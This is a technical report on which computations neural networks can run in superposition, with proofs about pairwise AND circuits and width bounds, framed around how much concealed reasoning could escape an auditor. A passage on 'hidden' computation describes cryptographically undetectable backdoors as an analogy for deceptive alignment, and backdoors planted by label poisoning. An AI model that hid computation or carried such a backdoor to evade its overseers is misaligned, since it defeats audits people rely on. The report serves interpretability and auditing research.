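# Limits on which computations neural networks can hide in superposition

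## What superposition is and what it would mean to hide a computation in it

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations, with one per neuron. The number of neurons is the layer's width, $d$. If each neuron stood for one property, a layer of 1,000 neurons could track 1,000 properties. In superposition, properties share neurons, so the layer can track more than 1,000, with small errors that the network tolerates. This makes the network harder to inspect, because no single neuron corresponds to a given property, and an auditor who examines neurons one at a time might miss a computation that runs across many shared ones.

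### Features, directions and interference

Researchers call such a property a feature: "this text is French", say, or "this sentence mentions a dog". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea its present form. They treat each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A feature with value $x_i$ adds $x_i$ times its direction $w_i$, so with $m$ features the activations are

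$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_m w_m.$$

On any one input, most feature values are zero. The number of active features, $k$, measures sparsity, with a smaller $k$ meaning higher sparsity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

To use a feature, a later layer (or an auditor) needs a readout, a set of weights $r_i$ that recovers the value from the activations. Multiplying out gives

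$$r_i \cdot h = x_i\,(r_i \cdot w_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\,(r_i \cdot w_j).$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the error that other active features cause when their directions overlap with the readout. The interference would vanish if all directions were at right angles, but a $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ such directions. Random directions in a wide layer are nearly at right angles. Two of them typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, with either sign, so $k$ active features cause interference of order $\sqrt{k/d}$, the figure in *The Ball and the Box* (2026). With 100 active features and 10,000 neurons, the interference is about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1.

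Sparsity can let a network represent more features than it has dimensions without ambiguity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They place red, green and blue 120 degrees apart in a plane and represent a colour by the sum of its parts. A dark red (one third of full red, nothing else) then has the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds each of green and blue), so no readout can tell them apart. But if at most two of the three primaries are ever active together, each remaining colour has its own point, and two dimensions are enough for three features.

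### Two features in one dimension

How well a stored feature can be recovered depends heavily on the readout. Even the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, shows this, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work it out in full in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The network gives them opposite directions, $+1$ and $-1$, and so stores $h = x_1 - x_2$.

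One possible readout uses a ReLU, a common nonlinear step in neural networks, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It takes $\text{ReLU}(h)$ as its estimate of $x_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ as its estimate of $x_2$. A linear readout may only scale $h$ and add a constant; the best one for $x_1$ is $p + h/2$. For $p = 0.05$ the four possible inputs come out like this:

| $x_1, x_2$ | Probability | Stored $h$ | ReLU estimate of $x_1, x_2$ | Best linear estimate of $x_1$ |
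|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05 |

The ReLU readout fails only when both features are active and so cancel, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the readout explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of that variance, which is 89% at $p = 0.1$, 95% at $p = 0.05$ and 99% at $p = 0.01$. Sparsity does not help the linear readout. It leaves half the variance of $x_1$ unexplained at every $p$, because half the variance of $h$ comes from $x_2$ and a linear map cannot filter it out.

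To be useful, sharing must also produce less error than giving the whole dimension to $x_1$ and always reporting $x_2$ as absent. That alternative has an expected squared error of $p$, while sharing with the ReLU readout has an expected squared error of $2p^2$, so sharing is better as long as each feature is active less than half the time.

Training does find this arrangement. When Elhage and colleagues made the features in their small networks sparser, opposite pairs were the first shared arrangement to appear. Without the ReLU at the output, the same networks kept only the $d$ most important features. A linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to labelled examples, would score poorly on two features that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a low probe score that a feature is absent, as Shi and colleagues point out.

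Width only weakly limits how many features a network can store. If any two feature directions overlap by at most $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can disturb a readout by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that for $m$ features and a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough, and that linear readouts need nearly that much. Older results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, reduce the width to order $k \log(m/k)$ when the readout may solve an optimisation problem for each input. In both cases, if the number of active features stays fixed, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, so squaring that total roughly doubles the width.

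### Neurons that respond to several things

A layer with more features than neurons must contain neurons that respond to several features. These neurons are called polysemantic, and neurons that respond to only one feature are called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. For example, if two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation separates the features without loss. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlapping directions and recoverable values, not by how single neurons respond.

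A polysemantic neuron in a language model hints at superposition but doesn't establish it, because polysemanticity can have other causes. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers $x$ and $y$. A natural method is to approximate the squares of $x + y$ and $x - y$ and take the difference. The neurons then respond to both numbers, although the problem has only two dimensions and nothing needs compressing.

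### Storing a feature and computing a new one

Everything up to this point concerns storage: some earlier layer has computed the features, and the activations carry them along. Computing a new feature from old ones asks for more. The standard test case is AND, a feature that is active exactly when two others are. No weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with or without a constant, equals their AND. Any such sum gives the same total over the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) as over (1, 0) and (0, 1), whereas AND gives 1 for one pair of inputs and 0 for the other. So the network needs a nonlinear step, and a single neuron can supply it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start from this neuron:

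$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2.$$

The sum inside the bracket is −1 when neither feature is active, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are; the ReLU turns the −1 into 0. A readout with a threshold could also compute the AND from the stored values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, but then the layer has only stored its inputs.

A network that used one neuron per AND would need 499,500 neurons to compute the AND of every pair among 1,000 features. Each neuron would be monosemantic and therefore easy to audit, but the network would be impractically large. Computation in superposition means computing more new features than there are neurons by having the features share neurons. Hänni and colleagues construct networks that do this for AND. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove an exponential gap between the width needed to compute in this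 way and the width that suffices to store the results.

Authors use "computation in superposition" differently. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) uses it only for layers whose inputs already share directions, and uses "compressed computation" for layers with too few neurons. This report uses "computation in superposition" for computation with too few neurons, whether or not the inputs overlap, because the number of neurons limits how much a layer can compute. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, storage and computation tend to happen in different places. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) places storage in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, and computation in the neurons.

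### Two meanings of "dense"

A dense feature is active on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at an activation frequency of one in ten. The paper studies sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Dense features are poorly suited to superposition because they interfere with their neighbours so often. In the one-dimensional example, the ReLU readout explains none of the variance once $p$ reaches one half.

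A circuit is dense when each function it computes uses many neurons. A dense circuit can still work on sparse features. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with only three inputs active at a time. In the circuit that training found, every neuron contributed to every output.

### Three meanings of "hidden"

A probe can recover information from a network's activations even when nothing downstream depends on it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count up to ten objects in simple pictures. In the last layers, a linear probe on the patches that contained objects gave the total count with over 90% accuracy. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a picture with a different count (activation patching), the model's answer did not change. *Decodability is Not Causality*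 (2026) reports something similar for probes of behaviour. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the output much less often than removing features that the probe and the model shared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may detect only something that correlates with the property in its label. An auditor who mistakes either kind of result for secret reasoning raises a false alarm.

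The opposite case, in which the model uses information that the auditor's tools miss, occurred in the same counting model. In the middle layers, the probe recovered little about the count from the object patches. But when Huang and Chang copied one such patch from a two-object picture into a one-object picture, the answer changed from 1 to 2, so the patches were carrying something that determined the count. The probe that failed was a linear one for the total count, and a different probe might succeed. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the patches hold weak traces that later layers combine. "Hidden" in this sense always means hidden from particular tools. For example, a linear probe can't recover the two features in one dimension, but a ReLU can.

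In the strongest sense, a computation is hidden if no efficient test can detect it. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes backdoors that are hidden in this way. A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its behaviour on inputs with a secret trigger. Cryptographers have shown how to plant one by modifying a training algorithm called Random Fourier Features. Under a cryptographic assumption, even a defender who can see every weight cannot feasibly tell the altered model from an ordinary one. A defender who checks each input as it arrives may still catch the trigger if the model is smooth enough. ARC also has a stronger construction that defeats efficient checks of this kind, again under cryptographic assumptions. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise, but finds it much more plausible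 that training could obscure a computation in a looser way.

Whether a defender can recover the secret also depends on how it gets into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that enter only through the labels on training examples. The model learns the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with full access and as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. The result does not guarantee that a defender will notice the backdoor or obtain the examples.

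None of these meanings is the same as superposition. A neuron that computes only one AND, for one secret condition, is not in superposition with anything, yet an auditor with millions of neurons to check may never look at it. The secrecy of the cryptographers' backdoor depends on the assumed hardness of a mathematical problem, not on a shortage of neurons. Conversely, Newgas's circuit packs 4,950 ANDs into 1,000 neurons, but a linear readout recovers them with some noise. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (2025) gives a method for finding the feature directions themselves, even when they outnumber the dimensions. The method requires querying the function on chosen inputs, and the features must meet certain non-degeneracy conditions.

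Whether superposition helps a network conceal anything therefore depends on what the network can compute in superposition. This report covers which computations can run on shared neurons, which need neurons or directions of their own, and how firmly proofs and experiments establish each answer. The answers bear on how much concealed reasoning (computation that affects a model's behaviour but does not appear in the text it writes) a network of a given size could do, and on what an audit would need in order to find it.

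## Proofs about pairwise logic: what fits and what does not

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than one per AND, when there are many features and only a few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (ICLR 2026) prove a limit on how far computations can share neurons in this way, and construct networks that come close to it. Some of Hänni and colleagues' networks look smaller than the limit allows. They don't break it, and the reason they don't also determines what the limit implies about hidden circuits.

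### Every pairwise AND on shared neurons

In the task that Hänni and colleagues call universal AND, a single layer receives $m$ inputs, each 0 or 1, of which at most $k$ are 1 at once. The layer must compute the AND of every pair so that a linear readout can recover it with an error below $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input.

They choose the connections at random. Each neuron connects to each input with probability $p$, always with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. Its output is therefore

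$$\text{ReLU}(\text{number of active inputs it connects to} - 1).$$

The neuron outputs 0 when at most one of its inputs is active, and 1 when two are. The output is the same whichever two are active. To check whether inputs A and B are both active, the readout averages over all the neurons that connect to both. Each neuron contributes to the readouts of many pairs, but each pair has its own set of neurons.

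Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.1. An input then connects to about 1,000 neurons, a pair of inputs shares about 100, and three inputs share about 10. With three inputs active, the readout for A AND B typically behaves like this:

| Active inputs | Output of the 100 neurons that A and B share | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 90 output 1; the 10 that also connect to C output 2 | 1.1 |
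| A, C, D | 18 connect to C or D and output 1; one connects to both and outputs 2; the rest output 0 | 0.2 |
| C, D, E | about 3 connect to two or more of C, D and E; the rest output 0 | 0.03 |

A threshold at 0.5 gives the right answer in each row, with a fiftieth of the 499,500 neurons that separate ANDs would need.

The errors in the table come from neurons that A and B share and that also connect to another active input. About a fraction $p$ of the shared neurons connect to any given third input. If A is active, B is not, and $k - 1$ other inputs are active, the readout is therefore about $(k-1)p$ when it should be 0. Sparsity matters because this error grows with the number of active inputs. With 20 active inputs instead of three, the readout would be about 1.9, more than a true AND produces when nothing else is active.

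A lower connection probability $p$ reduces the error, but it also reduces the number of neurons each pair shares, which is about $p^2 d$ in a layer of width $d$. If $p$ is too low, some pairs share no neurons and have no readout. Hänni and colleagues set $p = \log^2 m / \sqrt{d}$. Each pair then shares about $\log^4 m$ neurons, and the error is at most of order $k^2 \log^2 m / \sqrt{d}$, so it shrinks as the layer gets wider.

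A proof that covers every allowed input must account for extreme values as well as typical ones. In the example, three inputs share about 10 neurons on average, but there are 166 million ways to choose three inputs, and by chance the largest overlap would exceed 30. The logarithmic factors in the theorem make the layer wide enough to handle such rare cases.

### How wide the layer has to be

For a fixed number of active inputs, the theorem gives a sufficient width of order

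$$d = \frac{\log^8 m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

As $m$ grows, this width becomes tiny compared with the $m(m-1)/2$ neurons of the one-per-AND design, but it is still large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that, with logarithms to base 2, $\log^8 m$ is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million inputs. One neuron per AND would take $5 \times 10^{11}$, so the shared design needs about a twentieth as many neurons if $\varepsilon$ is 1, but that tolerance is too loose to be useful. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the width is 100 times greater, which makes the shared design larger than the one-per-AND design. Ignoring all other constants, the shared design is smaller at this tolerance only beyond about three million inputs.

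The eighth power probably comes from a loose proof. An error of order $\log^2 m / \sqrt{d}$ requires a width of only $\log^4 m / \varepsilon^2$, which for a million inputs is about 160,000 divided by $\varepsilon^2$. The published sketch uses the looser figure $\log^4 m / \sqrt{d}$ for the total error, and squaring that gives the eighth power. With either error bound, the theorem describes how the width grows but does not predict the size of a real layer. Shi and colleagues also note that a practical estimate would need an analysis at finite widths.

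So far each input has had its own coordinate, but inside a deep network, the inputs to a layer are usually already in superposition. The construction handles this by building a linear readout into the weights. A neuron that should connect to certain features uses the sum of their readout directions as its weight vector. Each readout adds some interference, which accumulates in the neuron.

A rough calculation, leaving out logarithms and treating $k$ as fixed, shows the cost. A neuron connects to about $m/\sqrt{d}$ features. Each readout contributes an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with a random sign, so the errors add up to about

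$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\sqrt{m}}{d^{3/4}}.$$

This stays small if $d$ is well above $m^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 neurons for a million features before logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues' abstract gives the same exponent. Their formal theorem for superposed inputs has a smaller width, of order $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithms, and a later corollary allows $m$ to be any fixed power of $d$. They don't reconcile these figures, and parts of their appendix are still in note form, so the exact exponent for superposed inputs is less certain than the result for separate inputs. All three versions need far fewer neurons than there are pairs.

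### ANDs in a random layer

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases can make every pairwise AND readable, so nobody has to design the connections. A width of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, again up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed number of active inputs.

The readout for A AND B adds a neuron's output if A and B enter the neuron with weights of the same sign, and subtracts it if the signs differ. When either input is inactive, its weight has no effect on the neuron's output, so the additions and subtractions cancel on average. When both are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and push the neuron's input further from zero. The ReLU discards the negative pushes and keeps the positive ones, so neurons with agreeing signs have a higher average output than neurons with differing signs. The readout is scaled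 to make this difference 1, and the remaining error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$.

This theorem makes it more plausible that computation in superposition occurs in ordinary networks, because training would not have to find a precise arrangement of weights. It is also another reason not to treat a successful probe of a language model as evidence that the model uses the feature, because a suitable probe can read the AND of two features even from an untrained layer.

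### Why the readout needs a margin

Hänni and colleagues require a readout to come within $\varepsilon$ of the feature's true value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. The more common standard, linear separability, is weaker. A feature is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the activations is higher on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it, even if the gap is arbitrarily small.

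A guaranteed margin lets the next layer build on the result. If the readouts $r_A$ and $r_B$ each have an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the neuron

$$\text{ReLU}(r_A + r_B - 1)$$

gives their AND with an error of at most $2\varepsilon$. The error can still grow from layer to layer, so deep constructions need steps that correct it.

Linear separability does not guarantee that a readout can return nearly 1 when a feature is present and nearly 0 when it is absent. Hänni and colleagues consider activations that are points $(x_1, x_2)$ in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Feature A is "$x_1$ is positive" and feature B is "$x_2$ is positive", and each is linearly separable. But the points $(0.001, x_2)$ and $(-0.001, x_2)$ differ in feature A even though their activations are almost the same. A layer with fixed weights can increase the distance between two points by at most a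 fixed factor. If the points are close enough together on opposite sides of the boundary, the layer's outputs are also almost the same, so no readout can return nearly 1 for one point and nearly 0 for the other.

A layer can make A AND B linearly separable in this example, contrary to the paper's stronger claim that none can. Four ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is positive exactly when both coordinates are. But the layer cannot separate the two cases by a margin, so arbitrarily small interference can flip the answer.

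For features in superposition, a linear readout always leaves some error. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, state a floor for it. If every readout returns 1 for its own feature, the mean squared interference from another feature is at least

$$\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}.$$

With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this floor is a typical error of 0.03 per active feature. Random directions almost reach it on average. In seven random codes that Borobia and colleagues measured, the error of the best linear readout was within 0.05% of the floor. A threshold can then remove the error altogether, because any value less than one half away from the true bit rounds to that bit.

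### Networks for any chosen list of ANDs

Adler and Shavit use thresholds in this way. Their task differs from universal AND. It specifies a list of $m'$ pairs from the $m$ inputs, and the network must compute the AND of each pair in the listed order, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. In the basic version, at most two inputs are active.

To compress the inputs, Adler and Shavit give each one a random code, a set of about $\log m$ neurons that switch on when the input is active. To decompress, they average over each input's set of neurons. The average is 1 for an active input and close to 0 for an inactive one, because an inactive input's set shares few neurons with the sets of the active inputs. A threshold at one half then recovers the inputs exactly.

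Between two compressed states, the network has to bring together the inputs that belong to the same AND. Consider the simplest case, in which each input belongs to at most one AND. The computation then goes as follows:

1. Decompress the inputs.
2. Give each AND its own random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. Send both of the AND's inputs to that channel and subtract 1.
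3. Apply a ReLU. The channel now carries 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, apart from chance overlaps with other channels.
4. Average over each channel to get one value per AND.
5. Compress these values with fresh random codes and apply a threshold.

The decompressed lists in steps 1 and 4 have more entries than the network has neurons, so the network must never write them down. It doesn't have to. Decompressing, routing, averaging and compressing are all linear, so the designer can multiply the matrices in advance. Steps 1 and 2 become one $d \times d$ matrix, and step 4 and the compression in step 5 become another. Only compressed vectors pass through a ReLU. The threshold itself takes two more ReLU steps,

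$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14)),$$

which turn anything below 1/4 into exactly 0 and anything above 3/4 into exactly 1. Since no error survives to the next layer, Adler and Shavit can chain as many of these networks as they like.

Moving features around is the part that requires a wide network. Even a network that only permutes $m$ features has to read each feature out of one code and write it into another. Each neuron in the new code collects readouts from about $m \log m / d$ features. Each readout has a chance of about $\log^2 m / d$ of picking up a stray signal of size about $1/\log m$. The total error is therefore of order $m \log^2 m / d^2$, which is small only if the width $d$ is at least of order $\sqrt{m} \log m$. Just storing the same features would take a width of order $\log m$.

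### Inputs that affect many outputs

Output channels stop working when an input belongs to too many ANDs. Adler and Shavit define the feature influence of an input as the number of outputs it can change. An input with influence $t$ occupies $t$ channels of about $\log m'$ neurons each. Two active inputs with no AND in common then share about $(t \log m')^2 / d$ neurons by chance. With $d = \sqrt{m'} \log m'$, this overlap reaches the size of a whole channel, $\log m'$, when $t = m'^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a million ANDs.

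Below this level, Adler and Shavit use output channels. They expect most real cases to fall there, and they report that later work found output channels in small trained networks. For pairs of inputs above it, they use input channels, which is Hänni and colleagues' design. Each input gets one random code, regardless of which ANDs it belongs to, and the readout for a pair averages over the neurons where the two codes overlap. The codes have to be denser, with more background noise, but fewer inputs contribute to it. A million ANDs have two million input slots, so at most about 63,000 inputs can have an influence above 32.

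ANDs that combine a low-influence input with a high-influence one are the hardest. The code of the low-influence input lies inside the codes of its high-influence partners. Inputs with an influence above $\sqrt{m'}$ would still cause many false positives in this part of the network whenever two of them were active together. Adler and Shavit add a neuron that detects when this happens and switches the whole part off, while another part computes the AND of the two inputs.

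The complete network has a width of order $\sqrt{m'} \log m'$, about $m' \log^2 m'$ parameters and a constant number of layers. It is correct on every allowed input. A random draw of the codes could fail, but the designer can test every pair of active inputs in advance and redraw the codes if any pair fails. Allowing more than two active inputs increases the width by a factor that grows exponentially with their number.

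### The counting bound

Adler and Shavit's lower bound rests on a short argument. If a network has $B$ bits of parameters, there are only $2^B$ ways to set them, so the architecture can realise at most $2^B$ different functions. An architecture that can realise every function in a family $\mathcal{F}$ therefore needs

$$B \ge \log_2 |\mathcal{F}|.$$

The argument does not depend on the activation function, the connections or the number of layers, so it would also hold for a device that is not a neural network.

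To apply it to ANDs, fix a set of $m'$ pairs and vary only the order in which their ANDs appear at the output. There are $m'!$ orders, and each gives a different function, because activating the two inputs of one pair turns on a different output. So the network needs at least

$$\log_2(m'!) \approx m'(\log_2 m' - 1.44)$$

bits. For 1,000 ANDs this comes to 8,529 bits. In general it is of order $m' \log m'$. Permuting features gives a bound of the same form, for the same reason.

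To turn bits into neurons, Adler and Shavit assume a constant number of layers, each with a $d \times d$ weight matrix, and a constant number of bits per weight. Such a network has of order $d^2$ bits. It follows that $d$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$, which nearly matches their construction. Read the other way, $d$ neurons can compute at most of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\log d}$$

new features.

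The bound keeps its order even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of the test inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Adler and Shavit select functions from the family that differ from each other on more than twice that fraction of the test inputs. A faulty network is then still closer to the function it was meant to compute than to any other in the selection, which is also how an error-correcting code recovers a damaged message. Enough functions remain in the selection to give a bound of the same order. Adler and Shavit use one test input per listed pair, with only that pair active. On most inputs with two active features, every AND on a short list is 0, so a network that always outputs 0 would look accurate if it were tested on all of them.

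If we ignore constants, a layer with 4,096 neurons can compute at most $4{,}096^2/12$, or about 1.4 million, features. A layer of monosemantic neurons could compute 4,096. The explicit construction computes 65,536 ANDs, or sixteen per neuron, because $\sqrt{m'} \log_2 m'$ equals 4,096 when $m'$ is 65,536.

The constants matter when applying such a figure to a real model. Two weight matrices with 16 bits per weight would raise the limit from 1.4 million to about 23 million. But the limit stays far below the one for storage, whatever the constants. With constants ignored in the same way, 4,096 neurons could in principle store around $2^{4096}$ sparse features, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Doubling the width squares the storage limit but raises the limit on computation only from 1.4 million to 5.2 million.

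Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes. They also read the bound as a limit on how far models can be compressed by pruning weights, storing them with fewer bits or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Shi and colleagues are more cautious about the second conclusion, which would require evidence that a real model's task resembles the family of tasks in the proof, where the network must be able to produce any order of outputs.

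### Why universal AND does not break the bound

Hänni and colleagues' layer computes all $m(m-1)/2$ ANDs, and its width grows only as a power of $\log m$. With $m' = m(m-1)/2$, however, Adler and Shavit's counting bound seems to require a width of at least order $m$. They acknowledge that an earlier version of the universal-AND construction does better than their bound.

The bound doesn't apply to universal AND because it is one fixed function for each $m$. A family with a single member has $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the argument gives a lower bound of zero parameters. The hidden layer doesn't have to encode which ANDs someone wants or where they should go.

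That information is in the readout, which Hänni and colleagues don't count as part of the layer. In the example with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the hidden layer has about a million connections. Reading out all 499,500 ANDs, each by averaging over about 100 neurons, would add about 50 million more. *The Ball and the Box* similarly counts only the width of the stored vector and gives each AND its own readout unit, so a width of order $k \log m$ is enough.

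In Adler and Shavit's setting, the network must output the chosen ANDs in a compressed code fixed in advance, ready for the next layer, so the weights have to record which ANDs were chosen. If a second layer were added to the universal-AND network to select a list of ANDs and compress it again, that layer's weights would have to specify the list, and the counting bound would apply to the two layers together.

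Shi and colleagues rule out accuracy as the explanation for the difference. Hänni and colleagues allow an error of $\varepsilon$ and Adler and Shavit allow none, but a threshold would make the approximate readout exact too.

The stricter accounting is usually the relevant one for a transformer, because later layers have to use what earlier layers compute, and the weights that read a feature are part of the model. An outside auditor can add as many of their own readouts as they like, so the looser accounting can be the right one for them. They may be able to read far more features from a layer than the model could compute and use.

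### What the bound leaves open

The counting bound applies to families of functions and to totals. Adler and Shavit state that it sets no minimum for any particular function. Almost all functions in a large family need long descriptions, but a particular function, such as universal AND, can have a very short one.

A secret check made of 100 ANDs would use less than 0.01% of the 1.4 million ANDs that the bound allows in a layer of 4,096 neurons, so an auditor can't use the bound to rule out a small hidden circuit. The bound does constrain hiding a very large amount of varied computation alongside a model's visible work, because both use the same parameters.

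It is also unclear how to apply the argument to a trained language model, which is a single function rather than a family. Adler and Shavit suggest considering the architecture before training, when it could still become many different models. If training on differently shuffled copies of a text with $r$ words always produced clearly different functions, the architecture would need at least on the order of $r \log r$ bits. They leave this for future work. That premise is probably hard to prove, since training could well map many shuffled texts to nearly the same function.

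Much of the bound's strength comes from requiring the outputs in a particular order. Adler and Shavit also consider a network that only has to compute the right set of ANDs, in any order. The family then has one member for each set of $m'$ pairs chosen from the $m(m-1)/2$ possible pairs, so the factor $m'!$ disappears. If the list contains only a small share of the possible pairs, the network still needs on the order of $m' \log m$ bits. If it contains a constant fraction of them, the bound drops to order $m'$. For half of all the pairs among 1,000 inputs, the bound is about 2 bits per AND, compared with more than 16 when the order matters. When the list contains every pair, as in universal AND, there is only one possible set and the bound vanishes. If the network may make mistakes on up to an eighth of the test inputs, Adler and Shavit prove a bound of order $m'$ for lists of up to half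 the pairs.

In practice, order matters when the outputs feed a later layer with fixed weights, which needs each feature in a definite place, but not when an auditor searches for the features afterwards.

Finally, every construction in this section requires that few inputs be active, and there is some evidence that this is unavoidable. Adler and Shavit report an observation by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams about networks that must be correct for every combination of active inputs. If a single layer of such a network could compute any list of $m'$ ANDs with even slightly fewer neurons than ANDs (formally, with a width that grows more slowly than $m'/\log m'$), the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. The conjecture is about finding two lists of 0s and 1s, in a large collection of such lists, that have no 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes a number of steps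 that grows with the square of the collection's size, and according to the conjecture, no method is substantially faster once the lists are moderately long. This makes it seem unlikely that neurons can be shared among ANDs without sparse inputs, but the argument depends on the conjecture and covers only single layers.

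## Proofs about sparsity, gate type and depth

The networks for pairwise AND work only if few inputs are active at once. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (also titled *The Ball and the Box*), Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how the required width depends on the number of active features, for AND and several other gates. Their theorems have complete proofs, but most cover a single layer. The theory of deeper networks is less complete, and part of it consists of sketches and error estimates.

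### From one gate to many

In Li and colleagues' model, each of the $m$ features has a random direction with normally distributed entries. A random set of $k$ features is active, and the network stores the sum of their directions in a vector of width $d$. To read a feature, a gate takes the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction. The result is about 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not, plus interference from the other active features. This interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$, because the overlaps between the feature's direction and the others are independent and their variances of $1/d$ add up.

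An AND gate adds two reads and compares the sum with a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious threshold is 1.5. With two reads, the typical error in the sum is $\sqrt{2k/d}$.

If 100 of 100 million features are active and the width is 10,000, the typical error of a gate is 0.14. A gate with exactly one active input is wrong if its error exceeds 0.5, which happens about once in 5,000 cases. That may be good enough for a single gate, but a layer with a gate for every pair has about $10^{10}$ gates with exactly one active input, and about two million of them would be wrong on an average input.

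Among $N$ normally distributed errors, the largest is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ times the typical size (logarithms here are natural). To keep all of them below 0.5, the width must satisfy

$$\sqrt{\frac{2k}{d}}\cdot\sqrt{2\log N} < \frac12, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d > 16\,k\log N.$$

With $N \approx km$ and $m$ vastly larger than $k$, this is about $16\,k \log m$.

### Four thresholds for pairwise AND

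The figure of $16\,k\log m$ is the width at which the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero. A less demanding goal is that, on almost every input, the layer makes no mistake at all. Li and colleagues prove that this takes only half the width, because the gates share their reads. Among gates with one active input, the highest sum is the largest active read plus the largest inactive read. There are only $k$ active reads, so the largest of them exceeds 1 by about $\sqrt{k/d}\,\sqrt{2\log k}$. The largest inactive read is about $\sqrt{k/d}\,\sqrt{2\log m}$. The two together stay below 0.5 if

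$$d > 4k\left(\sqrt{2\log k}+\sqrt{2\log m}\right)^2,$$

which is about $8\,k\log m$ when $\log k$ is negligible next to $\log m$.

The expected number of errors is a harder target because errors come in clusters. On a rare input, one active feature has an unusually high read, and the huge number of gates that pair it with inactive features all fail together. In one deliberately extreme setting, none of the 4,096 simulated cases had an error, but the exact expected number of errors was $2.8 \times 10^{19}$.

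Moving the gates' threshold saves more width. Only about $k^2/2$ gates have two active inputs, while about $km$ have one, so the worst errors are smaller among the gates that should switch on than among those that should stay off. This lets the threshold move from 1.5 towards 2. If $m$ is vastly larger than $k$, it can move almost all the way, which nearly doubles the margin for gates with one active input and cuts the required width to about a quarter.

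The table gives the four results, along with what the full formulas give for 100 active features out of 100 million.

| Goal | Threshold of the gates | Width when $\log m \gg \log k$ | Width for $k = 100$, $m = 10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to zero | 1.5 | $16\,k\log m$ | 36,800 |
| Chance of any error goes to zero | 1.5 | $8\,k\log m$ | 33,200 |
| Expected number of errors goes to zero | tuned | $4\,k\log m$ | 24,500 |
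| Chance of any error goes to zero | tuned | $2\,k\log m$ | 23,000 |

In the example, the eightfold range in the third column shrinks to a factor of 1.6, because $\log k$ is a quarter of $\log m$ and so cannot be neglected.

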